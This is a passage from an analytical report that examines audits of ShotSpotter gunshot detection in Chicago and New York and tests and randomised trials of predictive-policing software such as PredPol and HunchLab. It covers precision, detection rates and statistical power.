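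Which percentage is fairer depends on why 8,346 alerts have no recorded outcome. The database marks 8,379 ShotSpotter records as duplicates, according to the inspector general's office, which kept them because it was counting alerts, not shootings. Since the two numbers are so close, most of the alerts without an outcome may well be the duplicates. If so, 10.9% is the better figure, because police would normally write only one report about a shooting that appears in the database twice.

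The count of gun crimes is imprecise too. It includes more than 1,000 cases of unlawful use or possession of a weapon, even though officers can find an illegal gun near the site of a false alert. But it leaves out 766 reports of damage to vehicles and other property, many of which presumably involved bullet holes. Adding them all would raise the share only from 10.9% to 12.7%, so the choice of which crimes to count makes little difference.

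A bigger problem is that 29,480 alerts, about 70% of those with an outcome, were coded "other police service". This catch-all doesn't show whether officers searched for casings and found none, learned that children had set off fireworks, or just drove past. New York's police at least separate unfounded alerts from unconfirmed ones. The MacArthur Justice Center had earlier found that 85.6% of alerts in Chicago led to no criminal case report, which fits the inspector general's results. But both analyses used the same dispatch data for overlapping periods, so their agreement mainly shows that they counted correctly.

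The inspector general's office also checked whether alerts led to investigatory stops, in which police briefly detain someone on suspicion. It could match 1,056 alerts, or 2.1%, to at least one stop report. Officers stopped 1,740 people after these alerts and recovered guns in 152 of the cases. Another 1,366 stop reports mentioned ShotSpotter but didn't match any alert number. The office read a random sample of 72 of them. In ten, officers cited the large number of alerts in the neighbourhood as part of their reason for stopping or searching someone, though they weren't responding to a particular alert. In one of these cases, a man shouted obscenities at officers, who patted him down partly because of the many alerts nearby and found no weapon.

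The ten reports show that a false alert can matter after the patrol has left, because it adds to a neighbourhood's alert total, which officers may treat as grounds for suspicion. Ten reports are too few to show how common this is. Neither the contract score nor the share of confirmed alerts reflects this effect.

SoundThinking points out that the report is about how the police used ShotSpotter and doesn't test the technology itself. The inspector general's office would largely agree. It made no recommendations, and it concluded that the records might be too poor to judge whether the system was worth the money. If so, they are also too poor to show that the system works. Chicago had agreed to pay $33 million for three years, and it extended the contract in December 2020, eight months before the first term ended and before the inspector general had published anything on the results.

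The company analyzed the dispatch data for the same period and says that ShotSpotter led police to over 800 more gunshot victims and over 150 more homicides than 911 callers reported. These numbers would be important if they are right, but the homicide count is surprisingly high. The inspector general's table lists only 242 murders among the outcomes of alerts, so if both counts cover the same alerts, nobody called 911 about more than 60% of those murders. In New York, the equivalent share for all confirmed shootings was 27%. Chicago's share may be higher because its records are hard to link, as the inspector general found with the stop reports. A 911 call about a man lying in the street may have a different event number from the alert about the shots.

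### What the unconfirmed alerts could have been

In June 2023, the precision of New York's system was somewhere between 13% (122 ÷ 940), if none of the 771 unconfirmed alerts was gunfire, and 95% (893 ÷ 940), if all of them were. The records are not enough to narrow this range.

Critics often treat the lower figure as the correct one. In the press release for the audit, Comptroller Brad Lander complains about officers "chasing down car backfires and construction noise", and in 2025 he said the alerts were "false positives" nearly 87% of the time. But the police had identified only 5% of the alerts in June 2023 as something other than gunfire. The press release also says that the police rejected three of the audit's five recommendations, but according to the audit they disagreed with one and took no clear position on two others.

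SoundThinking puts its false positive rate at 0.5% or less across all customers, but New York officers found 5% of the June alerts to be unfounded. That is at least ten times as high, even if every unconfirmed alert was a real gunshot. The data cover only one month in one city, and some officers may have attributed real gunshots to firecrackers. Still, they suggest that false alerts are much more common than the complaints behind the company's 97% accuracy claim would indicate.

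To get from the share of alerts that police confirm to the system's precision, we would need to know how often police manage to confirm gunfire when it is real. Calling this share *k*, and assuming that the 122 confirmed alerts were all correct,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.13}{k}$$

| Share of real gunfire that police confirm (*k*) | Precision |
|---|---|
| 100% | 13% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 25% | 52% |
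| 14% | 95% |

The disagreement between the company and its critics is therefore largely about *k*. SoundThinking gives several good reasons why it might be low. Gunmen pick up their casings, some types of gun leave less evidence, witnesses disappear, and officers may arrive late or have little time to search. But the company also cites Urban Institute research, according to which police departments with ShotSpotter are up to three times as likely to find casings because the alerts give a precise location. If the alerts help officers find evidence that much, it is harder to explain why officers so often find none. Both claims can be true if the usual chance of finding casings is very low, but the company would need to show that it is.

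The true share could be below 13%, because a 911 call can be enough to confirm an alert in New York, and a firework can cause both a false alert and a mistaken 911 call. The auditors found 911 calls for 89 of the 122 confirmed shootings but don't report how many of the 89 had other evidence.

New York's police made an argument similar to the company's. They said that a lack of evidence is "not definitive proof that no crime has occurred", and that the log records only what officers found on their first visit, so later discoveries could raise the number of confirmed shootings. The auditors replied that the police don't record such discoveries, so nobody can check whether they would raise the number. The police also argued that the mere presence of officers after an alert deters crime, but conceded that this effect is "difficult to quantify". Their stronger objection was that the auditors wanted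 a better performance standard but hadn't proposed one.

The police also argued, less convincingly, that it wasn't feasible to evaluate the system before the contract came up for renewal in December 2024. The auditors pointed out that almost six months remained, and they had sent the police a first draft of the audit in November 2023. When the auditors asked the department to publish its data on alerts, it answered that people unfamiliar with the numbers could misinterpret them.

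SoundThinking sent the Comptroller a 47-page reply that it says includes independent studies, success stories and testimonials (SoundThinking, 2024). The company later said that the police department's response had disproved the audit's statistics. The department disputed what the statistics mean, but the counts of confirmed and unconfirmed alerts came from its own tracking report.

### How to narrow the range

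The most direct check on the sensors is a live-fire test. Testers fire guns and set off fireworks at recorded times and places inside the coverage area, without telling the company's reviewers, and count how many of each lead to an alert. This would measure the detection rate and the rate of false alerts for those sounds. It wouldn't be enough to calculate precision, the share of alerts that are real gunfire, because that also depends on how common gunfire is in the area compared with other sounds that could trigger an alert.

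Police could also recheck unconfirmed alerts. Officers might find casings in daylight that they missed at night, or a laboratory might match casings from the scene to a gun that police seize months later. Each discovery would confirm an alert and raise the minimum of 13%. But this method can hardly ever show that an alert was false, so it would barely lower the maximum of 95%.

A blind review of the recordings could tighten both the lower and upper bounds on precision. Independent experts would listen to a random sample of unconfirmed alerts, mixed with recordings of known gunshots and known fireworks, without being told which were which. Their accuracy on the known sounds would show how far to trust their judgement. If they could reliably tell gunshots from fireworks, a sample of 200 of the 771 unconfirmed alerts would be enough to estimate that month's precision to within about six percentage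 points. The company's own reviewers couldn't do this, because they have already classified all of these sounds as gunfire. Access shouldn't be a serious obstacle, because New York's police can already play short clips of the alerts on their phones.

ShotSpotter's confirmation rate would also be easier to interpret if we knew how often police find evidence after an ordinary 911 call about gunfire. If police confirm 15% of those calls too, a low rate for ShotSpotter reflects the difficulty of finding evidence more than the performance of the microphones. Duke Law (2025) could not make this comparison when it evaluated ShotSpotter in Fayetteville, North Carolina. The city's police had kept a detailed "Ground Truth" workbook on what officers found after alerts, but they had no equivalent record for shootings that only 911 callers reported.

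### The contracts since the audits

New York kept ShotSpotter. In February 2025, the Comptroller refused to register the renewal, but only on procedural grounds. The new contract included an option for an extra year that city rules don't allow, and the police had signed it without the necessary legal approvals. SoundThinking said the police had asked for the extra year. Within two weeks, the company announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million that kept the 90% target. Its announcement didn't mention a target for false alerts. The police department updated its policy on using the system in February 2026, and the contract runs until December 2027.

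Chicago still has no replacement for ShotSpotter, although nine companies, including SoundThinking, have bid for a new contract. *Facing City Council grilling, Johnson administration suddenly announces gunshot detection 'pilot'* (Hecke, 2026) reports that the city's procurement chief, Sharla Roberts, had the technical evaluations of the bids by autumn 2025. On October 20, 2026, shortly before a council hearing on the delay, Roberts announced a trial in six police districts. According to WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System in 6 South, West Side* (2026), the trial was due to start within two weeks, and one of its aims was to "independently evaluate vendors' claims". Several council members suspected that the trial was a way to delay a decision.

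By November 18 the trial still had no start date, and it may not begin until early 2027, according to Focal News' *Chicago's Public Safety Tech Pilot May Include AI Gun Detection* (2026). That same day, the council gave Roberts 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*, 2026). The city may therefore choose a vendor before it has tested anything.

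If the trial goes ahead, it will be independent of the vendors but not of the city, which would be the deployer. The city has published little about how it will judge the results. Unless it arranges live-fire tests or a review of the recordings, it will have to rely on what officers find when they arrive, and most alerts will probably go unconfirmed again.

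## Tests of whether crime predictions come true

A crime prediction is easier to check than a gunshot alert. The software specifies a small area, a type of crime and a police shift, so anyone with the crime records can later look for a matching report. Two tests of PredPol, the earthquake-inspired software, measured different things, so their results are probably both correct even though they seem to contradict each other. A newsroom measured precision, the share of predictions that came true, and found that it was below 1% for a city in New Jersey. The software's developers compared detection rates and found that it predicted up to 2.2 times as many crimes as professional analysts did.

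### Ten months of predictions in Plainfield

The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) describes how the newsroom checked predictions from PredPol, which renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. The company's software made 23,760 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, between February 25 and December 18, 2018, or 80 a day. Each covered a box of about 500 by 500 feet for one shift of just over 11 hours. The reporters counted a prediction as correct if police recorded a crime of the predicted type in the box during the shift. They enlarged the boxes to 600 by 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses, which favours the software.

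They also removed 129 predictions because an officer had visited the box during the shift. Patrols are supposed to deter crime, so if an officer turned up and nothing happened, the prediction may still have been right. Of the remaining 23,631 predictions, fewer than 100 matched a reported crime. The success rate was 0.6% (32 of 5,722) for robbery and aggravated assault, which the software treats as one type, and 0.1% for burglary.

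Few boxes had a recorded visit because the city hardly used the software. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* quotes Captain David Guarino of the Plainfield police: "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all." Officials said that the system never directed patrols and that the recorded visits were coincidences. Yet the company's website carried a testimonial from a Plainfield sergeant, Larry Brown, who described a restaurant robbery 10 feet from a prediction and claimed to train more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes. Guarino didn't know about the robbery, but it could easily have happened, since 20 of the 139 robberies and aggravated assaults reported in those ten months fell inside a matching box. An officer could have found an average of two such examples a month, even though more than 99% of the predictions matched no reported crime.

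The success rate of below 1% reflects the number of predictions more than how well the software chose locations. The software predicted about 80 boxes a day, but police recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types in 297 days, or just over one a day. Even if each crime had fallen in a different box, only 1.4% of the predictions would have been correct. This doesn't excuse the product, since 80 boxes a day are of little use to a department with one relevant crime a day. The company had warned the police in Elgin, Illinois, that the software might not work well in places with little crime.

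Unreported crime makes the success rate look lower than it was, but the rate would still be low if those crimes were counted. According to a federal report that The Markup cites, only 41% of victims of violent crime tell the police. If unreported robberies and assaults were as likely as reported ones to happen in a predicted area, the success rate for robbery and assault predictions would rise from 0.6% to about 1.4%. They may have been less likely to happen there, because the software learns only from reported crime.

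Errors in crime records can also make a correct prediction count as a miss. *Evaluation of the MPS Predictive Policing Trial* (Bryant, Azhar and colleagues, 2015) cites a study of another English police force in which only 31% of robberies were recorded at the correct location. The average error was 193 metres, more than the width of a PredPol box. Burglary times are also uncertain, because victims often discover the crime hours later. In the English towns that Bryant and colleagues studied, the possible time of a burglary fell within a single eight-hour shift in only 45% of cases. This uncertainty may partly explain why burglary predictions did so badly in Plainfield. The reporters reduced location errors by checking hundreds of addresses by hand.

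### Would random boxes have done as well?

The Markup concluded that the software did "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map", but it didn't publish a calculation for the darts. A rough one is possible. Plainfield covers about six square miles (a figure that isn't in the published data), so a 600-foot box takes up about 0.2% of the city. The rest follows from the number of predictions and the length of a shift:

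| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes active at any one time, on average | 9 | 16 |
| Share of the city they cover | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| Reported crimes | 139 | 116 |
| Crimes random boxes would catch | 3 | 4 |
| Crimes the software caught | 20 | 8 |

The remark about darts is fair for burglary. The software's boxes contained twice as many burglaries as random boxes would on average, but random boxes would do that well about one time in twenty. For robbery and assault, the software did about seven times as well as chance, which is clearly more than luck. Random boxes are still a very weak baseline, because nobody patrols a city at random and some of the boxes would land on cemeteries and railway tracks.

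### The developers' silent tests

Police who act on a prediction can change whether it comes true, because patrols can prevent the predicted crime or uncover offences that nobody would have reported. In a silent test, researchers avoid this by withholding the predictions from officers and later comparing the predictions with crime records. Plainfield accidentally ran something close to a silent test.

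In *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, Mohler, Short and colleagues, two of whom co-founded PredPol, report deliberate silent tests, in which officers did not see the predictions being scored. The tests took place in two divisions of Kent, in England, and in the Southwest division of Los Angeles. For every 12-hour shift, the algorithm and a police analyst each chose 20 boxes of 150 by 150 metres per division. In Kent, officers saw neither set, and the researchers scored both sets on the same 58 days in early 2013. In Los Angeles, during a field trial, a random draw each day decided which set officers received. The researchers scored the algorithm on the 117 days when officers had the analyst's boxes, and the analyst on the 117 days when officers had the algorithm's.

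They later added two simple maps, which mark the 20 boxes with the most crimes in the previous three or seven days. These are the shares of crimes that fell inside the boxes:

| | Maidstone (Kent) | Sevenoaks (Kent) | Southwest (Los Angeles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 9.8% | 6.8% | 4.7% |
| Analyst | 6.8% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| 7-day map | 6.2% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| 3-day map | 2.9% | 3.0% | 1.8% |
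| Random boxes | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The algorithm beat the analyst by a factor of 1.4 in Maidstone, 1.7 in Sevenoaks and 2.2 in Southwest, and chance is unlikely to explain any of the three differences.

### The same boxes give two different rates

The percentages in the silent tests are detection rates, because they are shares of all *crimes*. Criminologists usually call this the "hit rate". The Markup's "success rate" is a share of all *predictions*, which is precision. The two are linked by the number of crimes per box:

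$$\frac{\text{crimes caught}}{\text{boxes}} = \frac{\text{crimes caught}}{\text{all crimes}} \times \frac{\text{all crimes}}{\text{boxes}}$$

In Southwest, 20 boxes for each of two shifts on 117 days make 4,680 boxes, and the algorithm caught 46 crimes in them:

| | Southwest, algorithm | Southwest, analyst | Plainfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 4,680 | 4,680 | 23,631 |
| Crimes of the predicted types | 986 | 933 | 336 |
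| Crimes caught | 46 | 20 | 34 |
| Share of crimes caught | 4.7% | 2.1% | 10% |
| Crimes caught per 100 boxes | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

So about 99% of the algorithm's boxes in Los Angeles also had no crime. A reporter who applied the Plainfield method there could have written much the same headline about a test that the developers present as a success. PredPol could also have advertised that it caught 10% of the relevant crimes in Plainfield, more than twice the share in Southwest. Precision was much lower in Plainfield mainly because there was only one relevant crime for every 70 boxes, compared with one for every five in Southwest.

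Which rate matters depends on what the police want to know. A sergeant with one spare car needs the precision, which is how often the car will be in the right place. The detection rate limits what the whole scheme could achieve. In Southwest, even if patrols had prevented every crime in the algorithm's boxes, but deterred none outside them, more than 95% of the burglaries and vehicle crimes would still have happened.

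### Allowing for the size of the boxes

Neither rate takes account of how much land the boxes cover. Anyone can catch 100% of crimes by marking the entire city. Chainey, Tompson and Uhlig (2008), in *The Utility of Hotspot Mapping for Predicting Spatial Patterns of Crime*, proposed a correction that has become a standard measure, the predictive accuracy index (PAI):

$$\text{PAI} = \frac{n/N}{a/A}$$

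Here *n* is the number of crimes in the predicted area, *N* is the number in the whole study area, *a* is the size of the predicted area and *A* is the size of the study area. Randomly placed boxes score about 1. A map scores 2 if its predicted area contains 80% of the crimes and covers 40% of the land.

Some claims that sound impressive have ordinary PAI values. *Étude critique d'un système d'analyse prédictive appliqué à la criminalité* (Benslimane, 2014) quotes PredPol's claim that it could predict 50% of gun crime in Chicago by marking 10.3% of the city. The marked area would be nearly 2,800 boxes, far more than police could patrol, and the PAI would be 4.9. *Plotting Predictive Crime Curves* (Wheeler, 2019) describes values between 3 and 5, in a different example, as nothing to brag about. In Southwest, the algorithm's boxes caught only 4.7% of crimes, but they covered 1.3% of the land,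 so the PAI was 3.5. By the rough estimate above, PredPol's PAI in Plainfield was about 7 for robbery and assault and 2 for burglary.

However, the PAI can also mislead, because it rises with the size of the study area. In Maidstone, the algorithm scored 85.2, about 24 times its score in Southwest, although it predicted only twice the share of crimes. This is mostly because the Maidstone division covers 393 square kilometres, against 34 for Southwest, while the boxes had the same total area in both. Doubling the size of any study area by adding crime-free farmland would double the PAI with the same boxes. Even the crude three-day map scored 24 in Maidstone, seven times as much as the algorithm did in Los Angeles.

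Chainey and colleagues thought their index would suit any study area. Bryant and colleagues warn that companies could exploit it by including extra land in the study area. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that scores from different regions aren't comparable, and recommend comparing methods within one region. This removes the effect of land area, but the result then depends on which methods are compared.

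### What the software has to beat

The analysts were a realistic comparison in one sense, since they were doing the work that the software was meant to replace. In Kent, the analyst spent three to four hours a day choosing boxes, relying mainly on where known offenders lived and worked. The Los Angeles analysts spent up to two hours a day, mostly studying maps of the past week's crime. But choosing dozens of tiny boxes every day is tedious, and people may be bad at it. About 13% of the Maidstone analyst's boxes were in places that had no crime during the experiment. In Southwest, the seven-day map predicted more crimes than the analyst did, although that difference could be due to chance.

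The seven-day map is also a weak comparison, because the algorithm had a year of data. The silent tests didn't include a map of the boxes with the most crimes in the past year, which the researchers needed to find out whether the earthquake mathematics adds anything. In Maidstone, extending the map's history from three days to seven more than doubled the share of crimes it predicted, so a full year might have closed much of the remaining gap.

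The algorithm's own formula gives another reason to suspect this. It estimates the crime rate in box *n* at time *t* as

$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_i)}$$

The first term, *μ*, is the box's long-term crime rate, estimated from the past 365 days. The second is the aftershock effect, in which each earlier crime, at time *t<sub>i</sub>*, adds an amount that depends on *θ* and fades at a speed set by *ω*. If *θ* is close to zero, the formula reduces to a map of last year's crime. In Southwest, 97% of the algorithm's boxes were in the same place the next day, and 62% were still there 30 days later. Since the boxes move so little, most of their accuracy probably comes from the long-term rate.

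George Mohler, a co-founder of PredPol, and his colleagues say that models like PredPol's beat maps of long-term hotspots in earlier tests on old data, including one on homicide in Chicago. Benslimane, then a student in Grenoble, checked a Chicago study that Mohler had published, using the city's public records of homicides and gun crimes. A simple map that divided the city into boxes and ranked them daily by their past crimes scored 0.559, on a scale where 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect. Mohler's model scored 0.557, a difference well within the 0.01 margin of error. The comparison is limited because Benslimane read Mohler's results off a printed graph and had no access to the commercial software.

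*Who Benefits from the Crime?* (Benbouzid, 2016) describes a similar check by the seismologist David Marsan, whose work on earthquakes influenced PredPol. Marsan spent a week fitting such models to burglaries in Chicago. In the best model, the aftershock effect accounted for only 1.7% of future burglaries, and Marsan doubted that the models could outperform an ordinary smoothed hotspot map. Neither check covers Kent or Los Angeles, where aftershocks may matter more. But together they suggest that a police department could get most of PredPol's accuracy by analyzing a year of its own records in a spreadsheet.

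The reported success rate also depends on what the software is compared with, so a single figure can't show readers how useful it is. After the Kent trial, the police concluded that PredPol was 59% more likely than the analyst's boxes to predict the location of a crime, according to openDemocracy's *Predictive policing*. ITU's *Crime prediction for more agile policing in cities* summarises a 2014 review of the software in Kent, which found it ten times more likely to do so than random patrolling. Measured against land area, the figure for Maidstone is 85 times.

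Bryant and colleagues directly compared commercial products with a cheap alternative. In early 2015, three companies and the Metropolitan Police's own analysts made predictions for Reading and Slough, two towns west of London. The analysts used a simple formula that gives a crime from the past week three times the weight of one from three weeks ago, and gives more weight to places near the crime. In Reading, the four methods predicted between 8.7% and 17.7% of crimes, and only the gap between the best and the worst was statistically significant. The companies took part on condition of anonymity, so the published report omits the police formula's rank.

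All four methods did best on thefts from the person, such as pickpocketing, in Reading, correctly predicting between 13% and 54% of them. The evaluators plotted one method's predictions on a satellite image and found that many of the successful ones were in the town's main shopping area, which includes a centre with 90 shops and more than 30 places to eat and drink. Local officers would have had little need for software to make those predictions.

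## Randomised trials of predictive policing

Predicting where crimes will happen is useful only if police can then prevent some of them. Randomised trials in Los Angeles, Shreveport and Philadelphia tested whether they can. None of the three random comparisons showed a statistically significant fall in crime, although two of the trials were so small that they could have detected only a very large one. The Los Angeles trial is known for a 7.4% reduction, but that figure comes from a different comparison.

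### Where the 7.4% in Los Angeles comes from

Mohler and colleagues ran their field trial in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, PredPol's algorithm and a police analyst each marked 20 boxes on separate maps for burglaries and vehicle crimes, and then a random draw decided which map officers would get for the next 24 hours. The two maps looked alike, and neither officers nor commanders knew that there were two kinds. Officers could choose their tactics but were encouraged to "get in the box" whenever they had time.

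This is a good design, because the same officers worked in the same neighbourhoods on both kinds of day. The obvious way to analyse it is to compare crime on the 249 algorithm days with crime on the 261 analyst days. The researchers instead estimated how crime varied with the time officers spent in the boxes, using this regression:

$$Y_{ij} = \mu_j + \beta X_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *Y* is the number of crimes on day *i* in division *j*, *X* is the number of minutes officers spent in the boxes that day, and *ε* is random variation. The constant *μ* is the estimated number of crimes per day in the division with no patrols in the boxes, and *β* is the change in that number for each extra minute of patrol.

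On algorithm days, *β* was −0.000978, or about one fewer crime per 1,000 minutes of patrol. At average patrol levels, this comes to 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, which is 7.4% of the 58.17 crimes the regression predicts without patrols. The 7.4% is therefore the estimated difference between algorithm days with average patrols and hypothetical days with none, not between the algorithm and the analyst.

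The trial randomised which map officers got, but not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers went there between calls, so they had more time for it on quiet days. Quiet days also tend to have less crime, which would make *β* negative even if the patrols prevented nothing. In two of the divisions, patrol time also rose during the trial. The regression doesn't control for the date, so if crime fell over the same months, the fall would look like an effect of the patrols.

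### Significant beside not significant

The researchers ran the same regression for analyst days and found a smaller effect that wasn't statistically significant. In the abstract, they contrast the 7.4% reduction with "no significant effect" for the analyst's maps, which sounds as if the algorithm had won. But one result can be significant and another not significant when the difference between them is well within chance. To find out whether the algorithm did better, we have to test the difference itself:

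| | Change in crimes per 1,000 patrol minutes | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm days | −0.98 | 0.43 | −1.82 to −0.14 |
| Analyst days | −0.47 | 0.51 | −1.47 to +0.54 |
| Difference | −0.51 | 0.67 | −1.82 to +0.80 |

The first two rows come from the published estimates. The standard error of the difference is the square root of 0.43² + 0.51², or 0.67, so the difference is only about 0.8 standard errors from zero. If the two maps were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 44% of the time. (Comparing the two slopes also removes much of the quiet-day problem, which should affect both kinds of day.)

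The published counts also allow the simpler comparison:

| Division | Algorithm days | Crimes | Per day | Analyst days | Crimes | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 62 | 346 | 5.6 | 62 | 347 | 5.6 |
| North Hollywood | 70 | 611 | 8.7 | 82 | 732 | 8.9 |
| Southwest | 117 | 981 | 8.4 | 117 | 986 | 8.4 |

The counts include only shifts with exactly 20 boxes. The paper mentions other shifts only in Southwest, where the analyst sometimes marked fewer boxes. The Southwest figures above therefore come from the algorithm's results for both kinds of day, which should be complete. If the counts also leave out a few shifts in Foothill or North Hollywood, the figures for those areas could be slightly off.

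In Foothill, the totals differ by one crime. Across all divisions, there were 1,938 crimes on algorithm days, 1% fewer than the approximately 1,958 there would have been if each division's crime rate had matched its rate on analyst days. Assuming daily counts vary about as much as chance alone predicts, the 95% range runs from 7% fewer crimes to 5% more.

Patrols might still deter burglars the next day, when officers may have the other map, and this would hide some of the algorithm's advantage. Mohler and colleagues think this effect was small, citing evidence that a patrol's influence lasts about two hours. But for the 7.4% figure to hold in Southwest, patrols must have deterred a good deal of crime outside the algorithm's boxes, which contained only 4.7% of crimes in the silent test there. That is possible, since a burglar who sees a patrol car may go home for the day, but it is harder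 to believe that the effect spread so far across the division and hardly ever lasted until the next morning.

The paper also projects that the software would save $17,258,801 a year across Los Angeles, again compared with no patrols, and that the analysts' maps would save $8,223,519. A department that already has analysts could therefore expect to gain about $9 million a year from switching, but this difference is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

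The acknowledgements disclose that two of the seven authors, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, co-founded PredPol, and that three others sat on its board of advisers. The remaining two worked for the police departments in Los Angeles and Kent. To their credit, they published enough detail for outsiders to redo the comparison, but few readers seem to have done so. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* warns about the authors' financial stake but credits the software with modestly reducing crime in field trials in both Los Angeles and Kent, even though officers in Kent never received the predictions.

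### Shreveport

Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, built their own prediction model instead of buying one. It divided districts into squares 400 feet wide and estimated the chance of at least one property crime in each square over the next month. Squares with a chance of 40% to 60% appeared in orange on the map, and those above 60% in red. The research organisation RAND evaluated the project with federal funding and published the results in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014).

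Six districts took part from June to December 2012. The police grouped them by crime level and then randomly assigned three to use the predictions. The other three also paid officers overtime to fight property crime, but sent them to places where crimes had recently clustered. The trial is therefore a fair test of whether predictions are better than an ordinary crime map, provided officers do similar things in both groups.

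Compared with the same months of 2011, property crime fell by about 40 crimes per district in the prediction group and by about 24 in the control group. The difference of 16 crimes has a standard error of 53.6, so it is far from statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 121 fewer crimes per district to 89 more, and it is probably too narrow because there were only six districts.

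The trial also wasn't carried out as planned. Commanders were supposed to meet monthly to agree on what officers should do in the marked squares, but never did. In two of the prediction districts, officers stopped people for minor violations and asked them about local burglaries. In the third, officers concentrated on drugs and truancy, and had to answer ordinary calls. That district struggled to find volunteers, partly because few of the cars available in summer had air conditioning. Across the three districts, patrol time dropped from 1,144 hours in August to 410 in September and never recovered.

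Officers may not have learned much from the maps. The marked squares hardly changed from month to month, and RAND's researchers heard officers say, when they saw a new map, that they already knew where the hot spots were. Officers valued their conversations with residents more, and said residents had become friendlier and more willing to pass on tips.

A vendor could still have claimed success from these results. In the first four months, property crime in the two more active districts fell by a statistically significant 35% relative to their control districts. RAND rightly treats this finding as exploratory. The researchers chose the period and the districts after seeing how the trial had gone, and ran 18 tests on the same data. The largest gap between the prediction and control groups came in September, after patrol time had collapsed. Gaps of similar size had appeared several times in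 the previous five years, without any predictions.

The gap reversed in November and December, when crime relative to the year before was higher in the prediction districts than in their controls. The control districts had greatly increased their own operations to stop thefts of Christmas presents, so the reversal doesn't prove that the predictions had stopped working.

RAND also estimates that the prediction districts spent 6% to 10% less than the control districts on these operations. The saving may be real, but the prediction districts used fewer officer hours partly because they couldn't find enough officers.

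### Philadelphia

The Philadelphia trial is the largest of the three by number of districts. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) tested HunchLab, which combines past crimes with data such as household income and the density of housing and bus stops. The company behind ShotSpotter bought HunchLab in 2018, after the trial. The researchers had federal funding and no financial ties to either company, but the team included the deputy police commissioner then in charge of patrols.

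They randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five. For one eight-hour shift a day, the software marked three boxes of 500 by 500 feet in each district, and police responded in one of these ways:

- In "awareness" districts, officers heard about the boxes at roll call and paid attention to them when they could.
- In marked-car districts, a police car also patrolled the boxes and did little else.
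- In unmarked-car districts, officers did the same in an unmarked car, often in plain clothes.
- In control districts, police had no access to the software and worked as usual.

The first phase covered property crime for three months in the summer of 2015. The second, with a new random draw, covered violent crime for three months the following winter. Officers couldn't patrol a single block without driving through the surrounding streets, so the researchers counted crimes in both the boxes and the cells next to them.

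Districts with marked cars had 31% less property crime in these areas than control districts. Awareness districts had 11% more and unmarked-car districts 13% more. None of these differences is statistically significant. For marked cars, the 95% range runs from 73% less crime to 78% more. The paper gives a two-tailed *p*-value of 0.208, which would mean that chance alone produces a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 21% of the time. But the estimate is 0.78 standard errors from zero, which corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.22 one-tailed or 0.44 two-tailed. The published figure is therefore probably one-tailed and overstates the evidence for an effect.

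Jerry Ratcliffe told the National Academies workshop that the 31% amounted to only three crimes over three months in three patrolled boxes. A police chief would have to decide whether that is worth committing a car and one or two officers for eight hours a day.

Small counts also make it easy to get different percentages from the same trial. The fall is 31% for the number of crimes, 28% for the share of weeks with at least one crime, and 40% for the eight hours after the patrols ended. Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020), in *Was the pope to blame?*, leave out the surrounding cells and get a 60% fall in the share of days with a property crime in a district's boxes, which was 3.3% in control districts and 1.3% in marked-car districts. Each group had five districts and 90 days, so these shares equal about 15 days and six days.

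The same paper offers tentative evidence of a wider effect. When the researchers plotted weekly property crime for whole districts, it fell below its expected range during the trial only in the marked-car group. However, the drop began before the patrols did, which the researchers attribute partly to how they smoothed the data.

Estimated violent crime was 24% higher in marked-car districts and 56% higher in awareness districts than in control districts, though again neither difference was statistically significant. The software is unlikely to have caused these differences. The relevant areas of all five control districts had only 24 violent crimes in total over three months, so a few extra robberies could produce such percentages.

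Even a clear success would not have shown that HunchLab's predictions were good. The marked-car districts got both the predictions and a dedicated patrol car, while the control districts got neither. Sending a dedicated car wherever a sergeant guessed crime would occur might have worked just as well. Ratcliffe and colleagues acknowledge this and say they aimed to find out what police should do with predictions, not to evaluate the software. They also restricted the software in ways that probably made it less accurate. It had to mark three boxes in every district, however quiet, and it varied the boxes slightly so that officers wouldn't get bored.

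### Why a null result is not proof of no effect

Suppose that patrols really do prevent one crime in five, and that researchers compare two equal groups of areas, one with patrols and one without. If *n* is the number of crimes expected without patrols, the expected difference is 0.2*n*. Chance typically moves that difference by about √(1.8*n*), and researchers normally call a result significant if it is more than 1.96 times as large as this. Power is the probability of getting such a result:

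| Crimes expected without patrols | Expected difference | Difference needed for significance | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 8% |
| 100 | 20 | 26 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 83 | over 99% |

With 100 crimes, about two in three such trials would miss a real effect. The areas that the Philadelphia researchers studied in the five control districts had 68 property crimes in total. Their trial was even less likely to detect an effect than this calculation suggests, because districts also differ for reasons unrelated to the patrols.

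Low power also makes positive results less reliable. In the first row, the difference has to be at least four times its true size to count as significant, so researchers who found a significant effect would report that patrols had prevented about 80% of crime when they had actually prevented 20%. If journals mostly publish significant findings, small trials will make patrols look much more effective than they are.

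RAND put the power of the Shreveport trial between 8% and 30%, depending on the test, and calculated that crime would have had to fall by about 30% for the trial to detect it reliably. Taylor and Ratcliffe found that the Philadelphia trial had a power of only 14%, even for a 60% fall in the share of days with a property crime. The title of their paper refers to a papal visit in September 2015, which limited how long the property phase could run. They calculated what would have helped:

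| Design | Power |
|---|---|
| As carried out | 14% |
| 180 days instead of 90 | 14% |
| Marked cars in all 15 districts with predictions | 24% |
| 23 districts with marked cars and 23 without | 32% |
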